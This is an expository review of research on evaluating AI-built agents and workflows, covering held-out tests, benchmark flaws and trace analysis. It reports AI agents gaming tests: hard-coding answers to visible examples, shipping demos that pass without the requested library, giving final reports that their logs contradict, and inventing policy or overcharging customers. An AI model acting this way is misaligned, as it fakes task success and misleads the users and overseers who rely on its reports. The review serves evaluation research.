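AgentSWE most strictly separates what the builder can test from what decides its score. In each of ten creation tasks, the builder starts with an empty folder, four documents that describe the agent a customer wants, and two example cases. It can submit up to ten versions within eight hours and receives scores and comments on those two cases. The evaluators then freeze the delivered agent and run it on six held-out cases. Ten editing tasks follow the same pattern, but the builder adds new features to an existing product and is limited to five accepted submissions in five hours. In five optimization tasks, the builder tries to improve a working agent's score on a public benchmark.

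The held-out cases deliberately cover requirements that the documents state but the examples leave out. One task asks for a translator of scientific papers. One of its examples translates a partly scanned document into Chinese, while one held-out case asks for a Japanese translation of a two-column paper with a paragraph that continues on the next page.

A delivered workflow that crashes, runs out of time or returns no readable output scores zero on that case. Otherwise, a judge model awards up to 100 points using a rubric the builder never sees. For the translator, 70 points depend on the translated content, and leaving at least a quarter of the text untranslated caps the total score at 35.

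The judge also sees the trace, so this is not pure black-box evaluation. One builder added crash recovery to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The requirements said that messages arriving after a cancellation must change nothing. In a held-out case, the conversation correctly ended as "cancelled", but the product had accepted 80 late messages and recorded each one in its audit log. Checking only the final status would have missed the error, but reading the audit log as part of the final state would have exposed it without the trace.

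The October 2026 scores are low. The builders are five models working through Codex, OpenAI's program that lets a model edit files and run commands.

| Builder (October 2026) | Creation | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Twenty of the 50 creation runs scored zero, and only three scored above 50. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the creation tasks and may have favored its own work, but it did not rank first.

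Scores on the visible cases gave little indication of these results. The eleven creation runs that ended development with a score of at least 90 averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. The most extreme example is an agent that Qwen3.6 built to answer business questions from a database. Over ten rounds, its score on the two visible cases rose from 38 to a peak of 99 and ended at 96. The final agent was a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. It searched each request for phrases from the two examples, such as "recognized net sales", and ran queries written for those examples, with their dates hard-coded. On five held-out cases it stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None". On the sixth it queried a table that didn't exist.

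The difference between visible and held-out scores has more than one cause. In creation and editing, the held-out cases test additional requirements, so a builder that ignored part of the documents would do worse on them even if it hadn't fitted its code to the examples. The optimization tasks are a cleaner comparison because both sets come from the same pool. The selected versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the held-out ones. Part of this gap comes from choosing the version that scored best on a small set, the same selection effect that lets a bad workflow pass by luck. Wang and colleagues also found code or instructions specialized for the visible cases in 14 of the 25 optimization runs.

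Providing more examples did not always raise the held-out score. On two creation tasks, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash zero, one, two or four examples and had it build the workflow three times in each condition. Going from no examples to two raised the average held-out score from 0 to 34 for the translator, and from 4 to 34 for an agent that turns documents into slides. With four examples, the translator scored 33 and the slide maker fell to 15. Three builds per condition are too few to show that extra examples do harm, but the results suggest that a builder needs some way to test its work.

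### Code that looks complete but doesn't work

Another common failure is what Wang and colleagues call a hollow runtime, code that looks complete but does no useful work when run. Of 270 held-out runs of created agents, 157 failed before the judge could grade them, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time. Some crashed because the agent tried to install software into a folder that the requirements had declared off limits. The time limit was a minor factor. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rebuilt all ten agents with two and a half times as long for each case, no runs reached the limit, but a third of them still produced no valid result.

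The paper also directly compares reading generated code with running it, which is rare. The same model that judged the held-out runs reviewed the code of all 50 created agents without executing it. It awarded up to 100 points for qualities such as coverage of the requirements, error handling and ease of maintenance. Qwen3.6 did worst on both measures. Among the other models' 40 agents, the 12 that scored zero when run averaged 44.2 in the code review, and the 28 that had some success averaged 45.8. Among Qwen3.6's ten agents, the hard-coded database agent received the highest review score, 38 points.

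A general review by a model was therefore almost useless for predicting whether these agents worked. This result does not extend to every kind of inspection, because the reviewer graded overall quality and did not check a specific rule, such as whether a refund workflow has a path that skips the date check. A reviewer looking for phrases copied from the examples would probably have caught the database agent.

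Running a delivered workflow does not always reveal that parts of it don't work, either. One builder extended OpenWiki, which writes documentation for software projects. The new version ran without errors on every held-out case and reported that its work was complete, but it left four of the five required kinds of output empty. In another editing task, the product rejected all 53 calls that the delivered agent made through its new feature, yet the run passed the automatic checks for a valid result. An evaluator who tests only whether the program finishes would accept both deliveries.

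The agents' own reports are also unreliable. In 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered anything, the finished agent reported an outcome that its logs or saved data contradicted. The builders contradicted their own records less often, in nine of 61 final reports on creation and optimization tasks. They claimed success in all nine, and none of the 21 reports in which they admitted a partial failure had such a contradiction.

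The same builder can score very differently when it repeats a task. Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks three times with the same settings. On a task that extends a tutoring program, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0, 33.3 and 56.8 when it built an agent that repairs software bugs. The main comparison includes only one build for each builder and task, so small differences between builders in that comparison mean little. The gap between visible and held-out scores also appears in the repeated builds. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's database agents reached 99 on the visible cases, then scored 11.0 and 6.5 on the held-out ones.

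### The case for reporting structure as well

Yue and colleagues argue in their survey that research on workflow generation should report the workflow's structure alongside its success. If a paper reports only how many tasks a method solved, readers can't tell whether the method found a better workflow, used more computing power or relied on hidden retries. They propose that every paper report at least the number of steps, the depth of the graph, how much the structure varies between inputs, the retries and failures in the traces, and the cost of building and running the workflow. They also recommend tests that reword the request or make a tool fail.

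Yue and colleagues write that evaluating a workflow's structure and evaluating its result answer different questions, so their position conflicts with that of Liu and colleagues less than it first appears. They don't claim that a good graph proves a workflow correct, and they want rules that keep superficial differences from affecting a structural score. They mainly want to explain why a workflow succeeded, which test results alone often can't do.

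The FlowBench results show why it helps to report details such as token counts. With a plan in both stages, FlowMind solved 50 problems, while the one-stage method that plans first solved 46 (both with GPT-5 in February 2026). FlowMind also used fewer output tokens per problem (2,780 against 10,013), so extra computation can't explain the gain.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSCOUT*, go further and use the trace while building the workflow. Their system starts with records of solved tasks, each with a request, a reference result and a log of the tool calls. It finds the most common pattern of calls, turns it into a first workflow, and then tries up to 30 changed versions. Each version's score is the average of two measures. The execution score comes from a model that rates the answer from 0 to 1 for correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity. Tool-invocation correctness compares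 the traces:

TC = L / max(K_reference, K_generated),

where K is the number of calls in a trace and L is the length of the longest sequence of calls that appears in the same order in both. Calls match only if they use the same tool with the same arguments.

Suppose every step of the refund workflow is a tool call, and variant A's merged step counts as "issue refund". For a recent order, A scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the defective variant B scores 5/6, or 0.83. Like the structural scores, the trace score ranks them in the wrong order. The ranking reverses for an item in good condition that the customer bought last year. The reference stops after the lookup and the date check. A makes one additional call and scores 2/3, while B continues to the payment and scores 1/5. Comparing traces can therefore reveal a missing check, but only in a case where the check matters, as with a test of the output.

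Hao and colleagues tested the method on 612 requests about finance, sports, travel and weather. GPT-4o built the workflows and GPT-4o mini ran them, so the scores are for models from 2024.

| Method | Tool-invocation correctness | Execution score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a fixed workflow | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| AFlow | no tool calls | 0.62 |
| FlowScout | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The AFlow workflows in this comparison call only models, never real tools, yet their execution score almost equals that of an agent that looks information up. The scoring method probably explains part of this. A fluent answer with an invented weather forecast could receive full marks for relevance and clarity, which make up half the score. Exact matching, as in FlowBench, would reject the same answer. The high score therefore reveals a weakness of this grader more than of black-box evaluation in general. When an exact answer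 isn't available, checking the trace for a call to a weather service would catch the problem.

For the agent without a fixed workflow, the trace score ranged from 0.19 for weather to 0.51 for finance, while the execution score stayed between 0.61 and 0.64. Either different tool calls led to equally good answers, or the judge didn't notice that some answers were worse, and these two scores aren't enough to tell which.

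FlowScout scored best on both measures, but only its search used the trace score as a target, so part of its lead on that measure comes from optimizing for it. Its workflows also took at least 24 percent longer to run than the two alternatives in the table. Hao and colleagues tested versions without the initial pattern, without the search and with a simpler search. None of these versions dropped the trace score from the target, so the experiments don't show whether a search guided only by the results would have found workflows that work as well.

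## Studies that looked inside runs that passed

An evaluator can find out what output tests miss by inspecting how passing runs reached their results. Several research groups have recently done this with agents and with software that agents wrote. A well-known 1987 experiment addressed a similar question with human testers.

### Testing and code reading in 1987

Victor Basili and Richard Selby compared three ways of finding faults in small programs. Functional testers could run a program but not see its code, so they chose inputs from the specification, including boundary values. Structural testers chose inputs that together executed every statement in the code. Code readers did not run the code. They worked out what each part did and compared the whole with the specification.

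The 74 participants were 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. Each worked on three programs and used a different method on each. The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 per hour against 1.8 for either kind of testing. The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing did about equally well and better than structural testing, while in the other group the methods did not differ.

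The methods also tended to find different faults. Readers found more interface faults, such as one part of a program passing the wrong data to another. Functional testers found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch. This is a little surprising, since branches are easy to see in code. Readers were the most accurate at estimating what share of the faults they had found, and functional testers were the least accurate.

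These results support using both methods, but they may not apply to generated workflows. The programs had at most a few hundred lines, and the readers were people who could compare the code against a specification.

### Perfect scores without the requested library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two coding agents rebuild an existing table for web pages in a different programming framework. The agents were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both working through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Users of the table can sort and select rows, resize columns and move around with the keyboard. The instructions asked for a library, meaning a set of parts that other developers can import into their programs, and ruled out "monolithic demos". The original table's code served as the specification.

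The researchers wrote 222 tests that compare the new table's behavior with the original's. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests operate a demo page that shows the tables. This leaves a loophole, because the tests give the same result whether the demo imports its sorting code from the library or contains its own.

Each agent did the job nine times. In three runs, it had no access to the tests. In another three, it could run the tests without limit and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions for those runs described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last three, the agent also had access to the tests, but its instructions left out that warning and some of the other guidance.

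Ma and colleagues then audited four functions in each delivery: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. They checked whether the library had code for each function and whether the demo used it. A function counted as unused if the library had the code but the demo ran its own copy, and as absent if only the demo had the code.

The researchers confirmed these verdicts with an ablation, disabling parts of the code to see what depended on them. They replaced a function's library code with a no-op, which does nothing, and reran the tests. They did this to the library's resizing code in two runs with perfect scores. All 29 resizing tests still passed in the GPT-5.5 run, but 12 of the 29 failed in the Claude run. They also disabled all 12 functions they had classified as unused, and no test result changed. Disabling three functions that the demos did use made tests fail each time.

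| Runs | Number | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs with an unused or absent function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Access, but the agent never ran the tests (GPT-5.5) | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, ran the tests | 6 | 222 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, ran the tests | 5 | 221–222 | 5 |

Seven of the 11 runs that scored 221 or 222 therefore lacked part of the requested library or never used it. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.5 delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet its final message listed reusable table parts, sorting and selection among the things it had built. Four Claude runs passed every test with demos that used the library throughout, but a reader couldn't distinguish them from the other seven by score alone.

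AgentSWE's overfitted agents failed as soon as they were tested on held-out cases, but these demos do sort and resize tables, so they would probably pass more tests of the same kind. This is what Krentsel and colleagues call an evaluation gap, because the written requirements included a reusable library and no test checked for one.

### What 18 runs can support

One clear case is enough to show that a run can get a perfect score despite a missing library. The experiment can't show how often this happens, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open. Even if the 11 high-scoring runs were a random sample of these agents' work on this task, seven out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31 to 89 percent. Other tasks and tools could have very different rates.

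Access to the tests seems to have caused the problem. If access made no difference, all seven affected runs would fall among the 12 with access only about 2.5 percent of the time. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the six runs without access delivered no demo for the tests to operate. The researchers wrote a demo for each of these libraries, and those demos use the library by design, so a function in these runs could be missing but not unused. One of the Claude libraries did lack a component for arrow-key navigation, though the audit recorded no problem there.

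The experiment also doesn't show that builders work better without tests. The runs without access to the tests produced real libraries, but these failed 33 to 74 of the 222 tests. The agents had mostly checked their work with small tests of individual functions, which never operated the table as a user would. The warning not to treat the tests as the goal may have helped Claude, which had no affected runs with the warning and two of three without it. The warning didn't prevent the problem in either of the GPT-5.5 runs that received it and ran the tests.

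### Customer-service successes that broke a rule

A workflow or agent can also reach the right final state but mislead the customer on the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Lin and colleagues used. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes airline bookings or shop orders. The benchmark decides success mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one.

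The researchers, from the travel-technology company Amadeus, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 also served as the judge. It received the company policy and the full record of each conversation, including the tool results, and applied four integrity checks. Each example in the table comes from a run the benchmark counted as a success.

| Check | Question | Example of a violation |
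|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Did the agent's actions follow the rules? | The system rejected the certificate a customer had chosen for a refund, and Kimi used a gift card without asking. |
| Policy faithfulness | Were its statements about the rules true? | Kimi told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that the policy doesn't contain. |
| Execution consistency | Did it do what it said it would? | A customer agreed to a transfer to a human, but Mistral never made the transfer. |
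| Data faithfulness | Did its statements match the data it had retrieved? | Kimi gave a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight that its search had listed at 11 p.m. |

Two more checks tested whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Cao and colleagues call a success that fails any of the six checks a "corrupt success". The next table shows the results before and after they removed these cases, including pass^4 (success in all four runs).

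| Agent and domain | Success rate | After the checks | Successes removed | pass^4 | After the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

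Between 27 and 78 percent of the successful runs broke a rule, misinformed the customer or failed one of the two service checks. Checking for these faults also changed a ranking, because Mistral completed more shop tasks than Kimi but fewer of its successes were free of them.

The violations vary in severity. In one conversation, Mistral quoted $69 for an upgrade, got the customer's agreement and then charged $209. In another, Kimi correctly told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be changed but didn't mention that an upgrade to a higher cabin was possible. The scoring disqualifies a run for either violation, so the range of 27 to 78 percent doesn't measure the share of successes that harmed a customer.

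Many of these errors are also visible from outside. The customer who agreed to pay $69 can read both the agent's message and the later charge. The results are therefore strong evidence against checking only the final database, but weaker evidence against black-box evaluation in general, which can also include the messages.

### How reliable are these percentages?

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed 124 of them. Removing the other seven would lower the airline rates by only two to four percentage points. They also confirmed 89 percent of a separate sample of 150 judgments.

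These reviews cover only errors that the judge reported, so they don't show how many it missed. This matters most for GPT-5, which was both the judge and one of the agents. If it tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes, its 27 percent figure is too low. The finding that all three agents had many corrupt successes is therefore better supported than the finding that GPT-5 had the fewest.

Checking the judge by hand isn't always reliable either. In one task, a customer asks to add travel insurance to an existing booking. GPT-5 refused, saying that insurance can't be added after booking, and the researchers' case study treats this as correct. Mistral gave the same reason, but another case study in the same paper lists it as a false statement about the policy, so at least one of the two case studies must be wrong.

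The researchers also found flaws in the benchmark. In the same GPT-5 run, the customer wanted to cancel a ticket that couldn't be cancelled under the policy. GPT-5 refused, found a new flight and asked for confirmation. The simulated customer said yes, but the same message contained the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 couldn't book the flight. The benchmark counted the run as a success because the database hadn't changed. It would have counted the run as a failure if GPT-5 had made the booking, which the policy permits.

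The judge flagged this run partly because GPT-5 hadn't made the promised booking, although Cao and colleagues blame the simulator for that. The run still counts as corrupt because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer to a human against the customer's explicit wish. Four of Mistral's 14 violations of execution consistency also came from the way the simulator ends conversations. Errors like these could change the percentages somewhat but are unlikely to explain rates as high as Mistral's.

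A fixed workflow can rule out some of these violations. If the refund workflow takes the amount in the customer's message from the same variable that sets the payment, the two amounts match in every run, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading the code. But if a model writes the message freely, the workflow can misinform customers as these agents did.

### Lucky passes in software repair

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that repair bugs in open-source projects. A repair passes if the project's tests succeed. The study examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks for what it calls lucky passes, where the agent reaches a passing repair by a poor process.

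For each task, the program merges several passing runs into a branching map of steps that led to success. The map never includes the run being scored. The program also labels each step as exploring, editing, checking or organizing. The score, from 0 to 100, is higher if a run covers the steps of a known route and moves from exploring through editing to checking. It is lower if the agent keeps going back or repeats failed attempts. Passing runs that score below 47 count as lucky, and there were 122 of these, or 10.7 percent.

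| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Short run with no checking | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused search | 5 |

Only the 41 partial fixes, 3.6 percent of all passing runs, suggest that the delivered code is defective. The program infers these defects from signs such as how few of the usual edits a run made, so it could misclassify a small but complete fix as partial. The 15 valid but unusual runs are like variant A of the refund workflow, which works but differs from the reference.

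The 10.7 percent figure also depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. They found the cutoff that best separated passing from failing runs on a different version of the score, then applied it to this one. Across models, the share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

The other version of the score, which ignores the test result, gives some support for comparing structure. A passing run scored higher than a failing one about 77 percent of the time. Comparing each run with every known passing run separately and keeping the best match raised this to about 80 percent. Low similarity to several successful runs is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is much too weak to decide whether to accept a particular run.

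Whether a lucky pass matters depends on what the company keeps from the run. If an agent delivers a sound workflow after 40 failed attempts, the poor process has only wasted time and money. But if a builder compiles a workflow from the trace, as in the experiments of García-Carrasco and colleagues, the workflow may repeat the trace's unnecessary steps or lack steps that the trace left out.

### Costs and delays

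Two runs can give equally good answers but use very different amounts of time and tokens. *AI-NativeBench* (Wang, Yu and Lyu, 2025) ran eight applications with seven models, in 21 variants that differ in how the components communicate. It recorded the time and tokens for each step. In most of the applications, several agents pass work to each other, for example to rank job candidates.

Runs that succeeded without a retry used about 48,000 tokens on average, while those that needed at least one retry used about 83,000. For one model on a task that checks documents for formatting errors, the figures were 16,000 and 318,000. Retrying may not explain the whole difference, because the runs that needed it may also have had harder inputs. Speed also varied between models, with GPT-5 averaging 46 seconds per run and DeepSeek-R1 averaging 590.

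An outside evaluator can measure a workflow's total time and cost, but needs the trace to see how much each step contributed. When Qwen3-235b ranked job candidates, one of the three agents took up to 88 percent of the time, so making the other two instantaneous would have saved as little as 12 percent.

The traces also showed that the models differed in which tools they used. GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini completed nearly all their runs, with pass rates of 1.00 and 0.99. Wang and colleagues compared each trace with a reference and gave credit only if it contained all the required tool calls, in any order. GPT-4o mini scored 0.64 on this measure and GPT-5 scored 0.35. GPT-4o mini also gave better answers in the applications with known solutions, scoring 0.67 against GPT-5's 0.55, so a stricter output test would have found a difference too.

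Other results from the same experiment suggest that missing calls are not a reliable sign of bad answers. In an application that answers questions from a database, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer score rose from 0.16 to 0.55 when the agents ran on different software frameworks instead of the same one, but the trace score was zero in both versions.

### Turning hidden defects into tests

A defender of black-box evaluation can reply that each of these defects shows only that a test was missing. The evaluator could import the library into another program, or check the approval log to see whether a manager approved a refund before the payment. Such tests often work, and some are better than the inspection that revealed the need for them.

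Ma and colleagues effectively ran the import test when they scored the libraries that came without a demo. For each one, they wrote a separate program that imports the library and displays the tables, and ran the 222 tests on that program. Running the same test on the other deliveries would show which ones lack a library. It would also show whether a function works when another program imports it. The ablation can't show this, because disabling an unused function shows only that the demo doesn't need it. A customer who wants a reusable library cares more about whether its functions work when imported than about whether the demo uses them.

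The import test took considerable work because each agent had chosen its own names and ways of connecting the parts, so each library needed its own test program. The six test programs had between 1,240 and 3,392 lines. One of them initially supplied navigation behavior that its library lacked, and correcting this lowered the library's score from 170 to 148. If the request had fixed exactly how other programs should call the library, one test program could have worked for all six libraries.

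The approval log is a reliable test only if the approval system writes it. If the workflow writes its own entries, it can record an approval that nobody gave. Even a reliable log doesn't cover branches that no order has taken yet.

Some corrupt successes are also easy to test for. An evaluator can compare the price an agent quotes with the amount it charges. In another of Cao and colleagues' cases, GPT-5 looked up a customer with regular membership, then called the customer a "Gold member" in a note to a human colleague. A test could compare the note with the customer's record.

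False statements about company policy are harder to test for, because an agent can phrase them in many ways. A person has to read the message or a model has to judge it, and model judges make mistakes. Automatic checks can also be too crude. To verify some of the judge's verdicts, Cao and colleagues checked whether the agent had taken an action missing from the task's list of expected actions. The new flight booking in their example would have counted as one, although the policy allows it.

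A few properties of code don't affect its output, so testing the output can't reveal them. For example, if a demo contains its own copy of the library's sorting code, a developer who fixes a bug in one copy has to remember to fix the other. Both copies may behave identically today, so only someone who looks at the code will notice the duplication.

The evaluator also has to think of a defect before writing any of these tests. Reading passing runs can reveal defects that nobody expected, and new tests can then catch them in later versions. But if the builder can run a new test while working, it may start optimizing for that test too. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, no test checked for the file needed to publish the library. All three Claude runs without access to the tests included the file, but none of the six that used the tests did, even when the library itself worked.

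## Studies of errors in graders and trace readers

A new test can be wrong, and so can a person or model that reads a trace to find out what happened in a run. Researchers have measured such errors mainly in benchmarks for agents, but evaluators of generated workflows rely on the same kinds of tests and judges.

### Broken tests in a coding benchmark

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. A coding agent gets a project and a description of a change, writes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30 percent of these tasks are broken.

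An automated filter first compared each task's instructions and tests with models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents that could run the tests and search the project examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1 percent).

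The reviewers sorted the faults into four types. The last column shows how each could look in a test of the refund workflow.

| Fault | Typical effect | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The test demands details the request doesn't mention | rejects correct work | the test requires a step named "check_date" |
| The request omits a requirement | rejects correct work | the test expects a restocking fee nobody mentioned |
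| The request is misleading | rejects correct work | the request allows 30 days, the test 14 |
| The test covers too little | accepts wrong work | no test uses a late order |

For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common label was low coverage, while the agent review found low coverage in 4.1 percent. By either count, most broken tasks have a fault that can cause correct work to be rejected. A discussion titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. Some of the unsolvable tasks have tests that require exact class names missing from the description.

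OpenAI's reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, so the other 445 may contain more faults. Weak tests probably went unnoticed most often, because an incomplete solution that passes them looks like a success.

Broken tests can raise scores as well as lower them. The best model's pass rate of 80.3 percent means it passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Others may come from memory, because a model trained on the original solution can reproduce details missing from the task description. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI itself mentioned evidence of memorization on this benchmark when it launched GPT-5.5.

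OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which it made only in February 2026, when it retired an older benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI hasn't published which tasks are broken, so others can't recalculate their scores without those tasks.

### Errors in the scoring software

Even a correct test produces a wrong score if the software around it fails to run it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated results on two public leaderboards from stored runs. One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), uses an airline customer-service benchmark to compare the Tool-Calling agent, which was designed for that benchmark, with the Generalist, which is meant for any task. Across nine models, the Generalist trailed the Tool-Calling agent by 13 percentage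 points on the 41 tasks that involve the database.

The gap came from how the two agents end a conversation. The benchmark checks the database only after the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a last message and quit before either happened, and HAL recorded these ungraded conversations as failures. HAL had graded 98 percent of the Tool-Calling agent's conversations but only 51 percent of the Generalist's. When Liu applied the same rule to the rest, the Generalist's success rate rose from 30 to 43 percent and the two agents tied.

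Part of this gain reflects a weakness in the rule, which lets an agent pass by doing nothing on tasks where the database should end up unchanged. Most of the gain came from such tasks. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's success rate rose only from 28 to 33 percent. But all 23 newly passing conversations on these tasks contained the required change, so HAL had counted solved tasks as failures.

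HAL's cost figures were also wrong for many runs because the software counted some model calls twice. One run that the leaderboard listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Since other runs had correct figures, the error distorted comparisons between agents.

The second leaderboard belongs to τ²-bench, a successor to the airline benchmark. Its software can regrade old runs after an update. For four files of telecom runs, it misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. It warned about individual calls but still printed scores that were 59 to 82 points too low. Correct repairs can also change rankings, as when an announced update to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

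HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added notices to the leaderboard, but the stored numbers are unchanged. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader graded. If that figure had appeared beside the Generalist's score, readers could have seen that half of its runs had no verdict.

### What a pass or fail leaves out

A test can be correct and run properly but still give too little information to rank agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of September 1, 2026. The top ten agents were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly.

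Stricter tests rejected 17.7 percent of the median agent's accepted solutions. This error rate varied between agents by about two points, while neighbors on the leaderboard typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that weren't tied. However, randomly deleting the same share of passes reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbors was mostly due to chance.

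A pass also doesn't record how far a result exceeds the requirement. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with numerical scores, which separate its top ten models into three groups. If passing a contest instead means matching the median human, five models pass 39 of the 40 and the three groups merge into one. This pass mark discards the margin by which nearly half of all runs beat that human. If passing means matching the contest winner, the newer models separate into two groups, but 89 percent of the earlier models score zero on every task.

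These results matter more for choosing a builder than for accepting a workflow. A refund is either correct or not, so a finer score would add little. Dong and colleagues also found no underlying quantity to score in the 80 tests they sampled from three other benchmarks, including τ²-bench. Cost is an exception because it can distinguish equally correct workflows. Six agents that tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by a factor of 7.3 in the tokens they used per run.

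### Checking the records instead of the reply

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's field for special requests is still empty. A grader that reads only the reply might accept this run, and the customer would discover the mistake at check-in.

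Li and colleagues had agents attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each in a test system called ThinkingBox. In one booking task, ThinkingBox checks that the booking contains the request and that the support ticket is closed with the right resolution. The agent can reach that state by any route, such as reading the ticket first or repeating a lookup. A judge model decides only whether the reply says that the room is subject to availability, which can't be determined from the records.

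Such a check requires control over the starting state. If the booking already contained the request, an agent that did nothing would pass. ThinkingBox therefore gives every run a fresh copy of the same records and lets the agent change them only through ThinkingBox's tools. A simulated customer supplies the booking number when asked. On a live booking system, an employee or another test could change the same booking during the run, and the evaluator couldn't tell who had made the changes.

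ThinkingBox compares a fingerprint of the whole database with the expected one, so it also catches changes nobody asked for, such as a second booking canceled by mistake. But an exact comparison can reject harmless differences, such as a note worded slightly differently, unless the evaluator excludes that field.

Microsoft also sorted the failed runs by cause. On average, 77.5 percent involved a tool error or unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. In 12.1 percent the agent made a wrong change, and in 2.5 percent it never attempted the required one. These figures don't measure how often an agent falsely claimed success, so we can't use them to work out how many failures a grader that reads only replies would have accepted.

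### Finding the faulty step in a trace

A failed final-state check doesn't show which step to repair. Someone has to read the trace to find that step, which is slow, and people don't always agree on the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts mark the decisive error in 184 failed runs for the Who&When benchmark, described in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The experts spent 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

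*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between annotators on 220 failed runs in its benchmark, TraceElephant. Agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.89 on a similar scale for 30 runs that annotators labeled using a shared list of nine failure types. Labeling took 20 to 24 minutes per run.

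Some disagreement arises because benchmarks define a faulty step differently. Suppose a model in the refund workflow misreads a photograph, and a later check misses the error. Who&When labels the misreading as the faulty step, because it looks for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. TraceElephant labels the later check, because the run could still have recovered until then. The same answer from a trace reader can therefore be scored differently on the two benchmarks.

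Several studies have found that models also often choose the wrong step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models on long runs, and *CatchBench* (2026) compared eleven model judges. The table gives the share of failed runs in which a model or method named exactly the right step. The runs and definitions differ, so the table doesn't measure progress over time.

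| Study | Date | Reader | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Who&When) | May 2025 | best of three methods | 14% |
| Barke and colleagues | February 2026 | GPT-5 with added checks | 36–83% |
| Chen and colleagues (TraceElephant) | April 2026 | best method, which reruns steps | 33% |
| *CatchBench* | August 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 45% |
| *Locating Hidden Failures* | September 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, software tasks | 18% and 19% |

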